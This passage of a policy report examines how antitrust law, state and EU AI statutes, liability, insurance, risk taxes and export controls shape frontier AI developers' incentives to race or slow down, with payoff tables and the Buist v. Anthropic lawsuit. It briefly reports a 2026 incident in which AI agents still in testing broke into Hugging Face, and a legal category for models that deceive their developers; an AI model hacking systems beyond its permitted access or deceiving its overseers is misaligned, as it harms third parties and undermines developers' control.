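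Developers could still argue that an agreement helps competition. Common safety tests, for instance, might let customers compare products and give them confidence to buy. A pause is harder to defend this way because it keeps products off the market. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. No court has ruled on that argument.

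The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue under antitrust law, and private plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their loss. Suppose an illegal slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for 10 million people for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million.

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those whose benefits to consumers are large enough. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their agreements qualify. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. An American waiver would therefore not protect developers in Europe.

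### Why a cure for a race can look like a cartel

A cartel and a safety pact both solve a prisoner's dilemma for their members. Suppose two developers get 1 each if they race and 2 each if they slow down together, partly because they spend less on computing. If they slow down, their customers lose 3 in total because better models arrive later. The agreement's value to society depends on how much danger it removes.

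| | Slowdown prevents serious harm | Slowdown makes no difference to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | +2 | +2 |
| Customers | −3 | −3 |
| Bystanders | +5 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | −1 |

The developers' gain is the same in both columns, and so is the customers' loss, so neither profits nor prices show which column describes the real world. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* strictly would ignore the 5 points that bystanders gain and strike down both agreements, while a broad exemption would allow both.

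The terms that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge. Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating are what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement exists. Cartels need the same terms because each member can gain by secretly producing more.

Developers can avoid some of the legal risk by slowing down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two firms watch each other's progress and keep to a slower pace without signing anything. American courts do not treat such conduct as an agreement in itself. But real firms may have to talk before they can see each other's progress or expect each other to hold back.

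### What rivals can do together

The table sorts joint safety measures by legal risk. It draws on Felstead's two analyses of pauses, the 2026 article and an earlier paper (Felstead, 2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Low | They have made no agreement |
| Share safety findings and accident reports | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans | The exchange need not reduce competition |
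| Adopt common safety tests | Fairly low, if each decides how to act on its own results | Standards can improve products, but can also shut out rivals |
| Hire the same auditor and all stop if one company's model fails | Medium to high | One company's result limits another's output |
| Agree on release dates | High | Customers have to wait for products |
| Agree on training speed | High | The companies limit the development of competing products |

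Small changes can move a measure down the table. If two companies compare test results, each may learn when the other plans to release a model and feel less pressure to hurry. A common test becomes riskier if the companies also promise not to release any model that fails it. An independent auditor who applies fixed criteria would help them argue that the rule of reason applies, but they would still have an agreement not to release those models.

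Good intentions do not make an agreement on prices legal. If two developers agreed to charge at least $30 a month so that both could afford safety research, a court could treat the deal as ordinary price fixing. Dividing the market, with one company selling to businesses and the other to consumers, would be equally risky.

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output. The charter doesn't define "close" precisely, so the clause may never take effect.

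### Buist v. Anthropic

The consumers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, began on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, six days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of those subscriptions.

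*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that appears to rest entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day.

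Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that the decision to proceed without one proves intent. They want triple damages and an injunction. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

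To win, the plaintiffs have to show an agreement, not just similar opinions. The executives didn't specify a pace, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit what OpenAI can build or sell. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence because it describes weeks of joint work, but that work may have concerned safety practices rather than speed.

The plaintiffs will also struggle to show how much they have lost. A chatbot subscriber at $20 a month had paid about $4 between Amodei's essay and the lawsuit. The companies also kept releasing models that autumn. To estimate damages, an expert would have to work out how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. These problems matter less for an injunction, which governs future conduct. An agreement to restrict output can also be illegal before anyone carries it out.

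News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026. In the meantime, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, and vague promises are harder for rivals and evaluators to check.

### The companies' case for a waiver

Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them. To enable them, officials would have to give permission but wouldn't need to attend. The argument for a waiver is that legal uncertainty can stop useful cooperation even when the companies would win in court. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state officials who aren't bound by federal decisions. Altman's reply suggests OpenAI is less worried, at least about the safety work it plans to do now.

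There is little direct evidence of how much cooperation the fear of antitrust enforcement has prevented. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already public. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that this fear may explain the limit, though protecting trade secrets would explain it too. Companies already share some safety information through an industry body without an antitrust waiver. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The case for a waiver is therefore stronger for a coordinated pause, where the legal risk is serious, than for sharing test results.

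Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 7 October 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for exemptions "a ruse" and set out their own way to structure safety talks. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep challengers out.

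The strength of this objection depends on what the companies are asking for. Amodei described a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The broad exemption would give the companies far more power over what customers can buy. Selfish motives wouldn't show whether an agreement would protect the public, since in the earlier example the developers gain as much from the pact that does as from the one that doesn't.

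### Guidance, exemptions and government orders

Officials could leave competition law as it is, explain how they would apply it, or change it. These options differ in who could still sue and whether they could cover an agreement to pause AI development.

| Option | Protection from federal agencies | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover an agreed pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | None | None | Only if a court accepts the agreement |
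| Agency guidelines or a review letter | Some, while the policy lasts | None | Possibly, but a court could disagree |
| Registration as a joint research venture | A court must weigh the effects | The same, and damages are not tripled | Not under the present law |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms | Only if Congress says so |
| Law requiring companies to pause | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a private agreement |

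The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Under these guidelines, they presumed an agreement lawful if the companies together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. These presumptions would probably not have helped the leading AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, and the agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance.

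A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and a company that receives no clear answer has drawn attention to its plan without gaining any assurance.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already protects joint research and bodies that set technical standards. Courts must judge such work by its effects, and companies that register pay only for the loss they cause, which in the subscription example would be $240 million instead of $720 million. But the Act's protection for joint ventures excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead proposes extending the Act's protection to pauses tied to specific dangers, if they are transparent, limited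 in time and open to review.

A standards body could write common tests and let each company decide what to do with its own results. This would use existing law, but the body's members might write tests that only large companies can afford to pass.

In 2015, Congress passed a law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance aimed at reducing frontier AI risks. The draft would also let federal agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported another attempt in September. An exemption for sharing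 information would help companies warn one another about a dangerous capability, but it wouldn't clearly let them agree to train more slowly.

A law that required developers to stop at a certain level of danger would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead also mentions a less drastic option. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to support national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would then be responsible for the terms. Trump has rejected calls to regulate the pace of AI, so neither route looks likely soon.

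### What antitrust experts prefer

*AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the experts and gave no count of their answers, so the results do not measure opinion across the profession.

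Several experts did not trust Congress to write a good exemption, and one pointed out that agencies can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can correct a statute. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. One preferred direct regulation, arguing that the developers' own incentives won't keep the public safe.

Guidance would work well for joint testing and information sharing, where companies mainly need to know which details to leave out. It would help much less with a pause. One of the experts objected that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, officials can promise not to sue over a pause that protects bystanders, but making it lawful would take an act of Congress or a power that Congress has already granted.

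### How outsiders could tell the difference

Outsiders can learn more from an agreement's terms than from its members' stated motives. For example, they can check whether the agreement would end if the danger turned out to be smaller than the companies had feared, as a safety pact should but a cartel would not. An agreement is therefore easier to trust if it starts when an independent test finds a specific danger and ends when a later test shows that the companies have fixed it, rather than lasting until its members decide to end it.

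An agreement that limits only the most capable models is less suspect, because a cartel would want to stop smaller companies from catching up. Members have no safety reason to discuss prices, customers or market shares, and a record of their meetings would help a regulator check that they avoid these topics.

Evaluators of an agreement to slow down would have to report whether the companies are using the extra time to make their models safer, as well as whether they have slowed down. Confirming only the slowdown would be as useful to a cartel as to a safety pact. A year's delay that produces no new safeguards and no better understanding of the danger would leave customers worse off with little benefit to bystanders.

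A government could also approve a pause only on terms a cartel would refuse, such as a freeze on subscription prices while the pause lasts. The companies couldn't safely agree to that freeze among themselves, because it would be an agreement about prices.

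## Laws, liability and taxes that change every company's payoff

A conditional promise works only among the developers that sign it, and only if each of them prefers mutual restraint to a race. A law can bind developers that would never sign. If it makes carelessness expensive enough for every developer, it removes the advantage of defecting and can protect outsiders even when no developer wants to.

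### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a government fines any developer that releases a model without the full three months of testing. If the fine is F and the government detects a breach with probability p, a breach costs the developer pF on average. The table shows one developer's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report.

| The developer's choice | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
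|---|---|---|
| Test | 2 | 0 |
| Release now, with no fine | 3 | 1 |
| Release now, with an expected fine of 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the fine, a developer gets 1 more from releasing now than from testing, whatever its rival does. The fine makes testing better by 0.5, so both developers test and get 2 each instead of 1. Neither pays the fine because neither breaks the rule.

Holding back is the dominant strategy when

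pF > T − R and pF > P − S.

T − R is the gain from cheating a careful rival, and P − S is the gain from matching a careless one. Both are 1 here, so the fine has to be more than 1/p. That is just over 1 if officials catch every breach and over 10 if they catch one in ten. If S were −1 instead of 0, an expected fine of 1.5 would exceed the first gain but not the second, and the game would become a stag hunt. Each developer would then need some confidence that its rival will test before testing itself, but it would know that the rival faces the same fine.

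A fine also works in deadlock, where promises are useless. In the earlier deadlock example, where early releases hurt bystanders, an expected fine above 2 makes both developers delay. Each developer's payoff falls from 2 to 1, but the total for society rises from −1 to 2.

### What current laws require

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
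| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, but report within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, with most duties from 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; give officials information and access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

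The state laws put their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. None of these laws limits how fast a developer can train a model or how soon it can release one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets a developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

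SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises binding, but only until the company changes them. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because California can fine a developer that breaks a commitment to pause but not one that never made the commitment. The ban on false statements makes public safety claims more believable to rivals. However, developers send their summaries of the risks from internal models to the state in confidence, so rivals can't use them to check a promise to slow down.

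The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from building or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the developer must provide names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than evidence of safety. A developer that fails to file the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

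Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

European officials have more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to access models and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can commission independent evaluations that include source code. It could use these powers to hold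 back a particular model, but the EU AI Act sets no general limit on the pace of AI development.

California's SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks that was a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, with catastrophic damage defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in losses. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was changed to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

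### Fines compared with the cost of waiting

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. If following its own framework delayed a model and cut revenue by 1% for a month, the company would lose about $57 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that loss, even if the company were certain to pay it. The six-month pause considered earlier might cost $15 billion to $28 billion in revenue, less whatever the company saved by not training.

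The European limit is much higher, but *Article 101* of the EU AI Act ties it to turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would limit a fine in 2026 to about $170 million. If its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its turnover for the year will be about $50 billion and the limit in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. That is a tenth of the lower estimate for a six-month pause. Losing the European market could cost Anthropic more. If a fifth of its sales came from Europe, it would lose $3.4 billion a quarter.

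Lawmakers had considered larger fines. The maximum in SB 53 was $10 million before they reduced it, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have limited fines to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

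The smaller fines may be enough to make companies comply with much of what the state laws require. Publishing a document costs little, and a company that refused would face bad publicity as well as a lawsuit. But the fines are far too small to make a company hold back a valuable model when the law requires it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Lawmakers have to anticipate a danger before they can write a rule against it. Liability requires less foresight, because it makes a developer pay after its system has hurt someone. Under a negligence rule the developer pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was, so a court doesn't have to decide how much testing was enough.

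Suppose rushing a release earns a developer an extra $500 million but adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident. The next table compares two strictly liable developers, one that could pay for any accident and one that would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion.

| Damage to outsiders | Average harm from rushing | Developer that can pay in full | Developer that can pay $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
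| $10 billion | $0.2 billion | Rushes | Rushes |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | Waits | Rushes, expecting to pay $0.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | Waits | Rushes, expecting to pay $0.4 billion |

In the first row, rushing gains the developer more than it costs outsiders on average, so making the developer pay for the damage doesn't stop it from rushing. In the other two rows the developer should wait, but the poorer one rushes anyway because bankruptcy limits its loss. The risk of a trillion-dollar accident gives it no more reason for caution than the risk of a $20 billion one.

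Liability can fail even if the developer can afford to pay. If the victims of a $50 billion accident could prove which model caused it only 40% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $0.4 billion and would rush. Attackers who combine several models, or who use one that anybody can download, make this especially hard to prove.

A law could require developers to buy insurance. They would pay the premium before any accident, and an insurer could charge less to those that tested more. If rushing raised the premium by $1 billion, even the poorer developer would wait. But insurers have limited funds too. An insurer that could pay out only $20 billion would raise the premium for rushing by about $0.4 billion, which isn't enough. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a flaw in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

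None of the three state laws gives victims a right to sue over a violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Even the developer that could pay damages in full would then have no financial reason to wait, unless a court was likely to find its haste reckless.

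Victims and officials can still use older laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards during model testing led to the Hugging Face breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

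A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as safety. An official can sue on the public's behalf, which helps when the harm is spread thinly across many people. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. This is an argument about an externality, but a court would still have to accept that public nuisance law applies to AI testing.

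### Testing before release and taxing risk

When a developer couldn't pay for the damage an accident would cause, officials can try to prevent the accident. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules like those for aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine each model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

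Requiring models to pass tests before they can be sold would change a developer's payoffs more than a fine does, because a developer that skipped the tests could not legally sell its model. It would also protect outsiders from harms too large for any company to cover. But developers would still gain from training quickly, since the first model to pass would reach customers first. Checks at release would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as when agents still in testing attacked Hugging Face.

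The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private testers might build expertise faster, but developers would have reason to hire the most lenient one, so testers competing for business could lower their standards, just as developers might. The government would have to check private testers' results against its own.

A tax on risk would leave the decision with the developer but charge it for the average harm to others, on the same principle as the tax on automated tasks. In the $50 billion example, the tax on rushing would be 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. The developer would wait, because rushing earns it only $500 million. The developer would owe the tax whether or not an accident happened, so even a company that could never pay $50 billion would have to take the full risk into account.

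The risk is hard to estimate. If officials thought rushing added half a percentage point of risk instead of two, they would charge $250 million, and the developer would rush. If they thought it added five points, they would charge $2.5 billion and stop some releases whose benefits exceed their harm. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but it would not reward a developer for testing its models well.

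### Rewards and sanctions in a model race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han and colleagues add penalties and rewards to the race between careful and careless teams described earlier. The teams enforce the rules themselves, for example by reporting misconduct or sharing staff and knowledge only with careful rivals. A careful team can slow a careless one, but doing so also slows the careful team somewhat.

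As before, s is how fast a careless team moves compared with a careful one, and q is its risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose each penalty takes the same amount of speed, x, from both teams. In a long race with a large prize, Han and colleagues' condition for careful teams that punish to do better than careless ones is roughly

q > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With s at 1.5, the results are as follows.

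| Speed taken from each team | Risk above which careful teams that punish do better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5, which stops both | 33% |

The strongest penalty covers the whole dilemma zone (33% to 78%), where carelessness spreads and leaves the teams worse off. It works even though it hurts the punisher as much as the offender. In most social dilemmas, punishment helps only if it hurts the punisher much less than the offender.

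Teams that punish carelessness don't take over permanently, because careful teams that leave the punishing to others do just as well while everyone is careful. Once those teams become common, carelessness can return. A government regulator avoids this problem because no team has to slow itself down to enforce the rules.

Han and colleagues also test a penalty that takes away only a careless team's earnings from the round in which it is caught. When the prize is close, this penalty doesn't change their results, because the careless team keeps its speed and can still win. A small fine is likely to have a similarly weak effect on a developer that keeps its lead.

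Powerful penalties that are easy to impose can leave teams worse off when carelessness is not very risky. At a 20% risk, two careless teams get 0.6 each and two careful ones get 0.5, so a penalty that makes everyone careful lowers the teams' payoff by a sixth. Han and colleagues, who count only the teams' payoffs, call this over-regulation. But the careless pair's total advantage is only 0.2, so if a disaster would also cause outsiders losses of more than about two-thirds of the prize, carelessness is worse overall even though the teams gain from it.

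Rewards avoid over-regulation because they do not slow development where the risk is low. In this version of the model, a careful team can give up some of its own speed to speed up a careful rival. In the dilemma zone, rewards usually reduce carelessness less than penalties do, unless they are large and speed up the rival much more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and strong penalties when it is clearly high. A government might reward careful developers with computing power or faster approval, although this would also help them advance.

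All these results assume that every team is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put the same game on networks where a few teams have far more connections than the rest. Carelessness spread much less on these networks, and Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. However, their simulations have at least 100 teams, while only a handful of developers compete at the frontier of AI.

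### Rules that stop at the border

A government can regulate AI models that are trained in its territory or models that are sold there. Developers can avoid training rules by building data centres abroad. Sales rules are harder to avoid. The EU's rules, for example, apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. But sales rules have little effect on models that a foreign company or army builds and uses at home.

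Suppose one country sets a fine large enough to make its own developer test, and the other country does nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, the foreign developer still releases without testing. Payoffs go from 1 each to 0 for the developer that tests and 3 for the foreign developer, which wins the race. In the stag hunt from the start of the report, the foreign developer can now be sure that the other will test, so it does best by testing too, and both get 4. One country's law can therefore start a wider slowdown, but only if the foreign developer would rather hold back than race alone.

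Export controls on chips can affect rivals that no law or promise binds. Amodei attributes much of the US lead to its controls, and wants democracies to share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had used such data centres to access chips they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses this access entirely.

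If Chinese developers moved at half speed, American ones could do the same without losing any of their lead. But the controls don't make anyone use the extra time for safety. They can also make a later agreement harder to reach, because China may see them as an attempt to win the race rather than to slow it.

Britain wants an agreement that includes more countries. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The principles will change developers' payoffs no more than a voluntary accord does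 unless governments write them into law.

China's public position leaves room for talks. Its economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. If China's leaders believe this, they have reason to prefer mutual restraint. But neither statement commits China to slowing down or specifies what it would want in return.

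### The case against intervention

Regulation can protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because compliance takes a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. Suppose that audits and reports cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.03% for one that earns $17 billion a quarter. Exempting smaller companies reduces this burden, but it also exempts any small developer that builds something dangerous. The findings in SB 53 state that such developers may need further legislation.

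Delay can also harm the public. If a new model would bring the public $2 billion a month in benefits, such as better medical research, a six-month delay costs $12 billion. That delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by at least 1.2 percentage points. The people who would have benefited from an earlier release are hard to identify, so officials may give them too little weight.

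Officials may also know too little to write good rules. Amodei, who favours strict testing, concedes this, citing Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, minor items can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A legislature may take years to revise such a list, whereas a company can revise its own policy in weeks.

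Even a good test would stop some safe models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but fails 5% of the safe ones. Out of 200 models, it would block 18 dangerous and 9 safe ones, and let 2 dangerous ones through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a disaster is than a delay. A government could also block releases to punish companies it dislikes, so Amodei would limit this power to the four named dangers.

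The lack of information is an argument for starting with disclosure, which imposes little burden and helps officials learn what to regulate. Amodei supported the state transparency laws for this reason and now considers them inadequate. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. Waiting for better evidence makes a badly designed rule less likely, but leaves developers free to race in the meantime.
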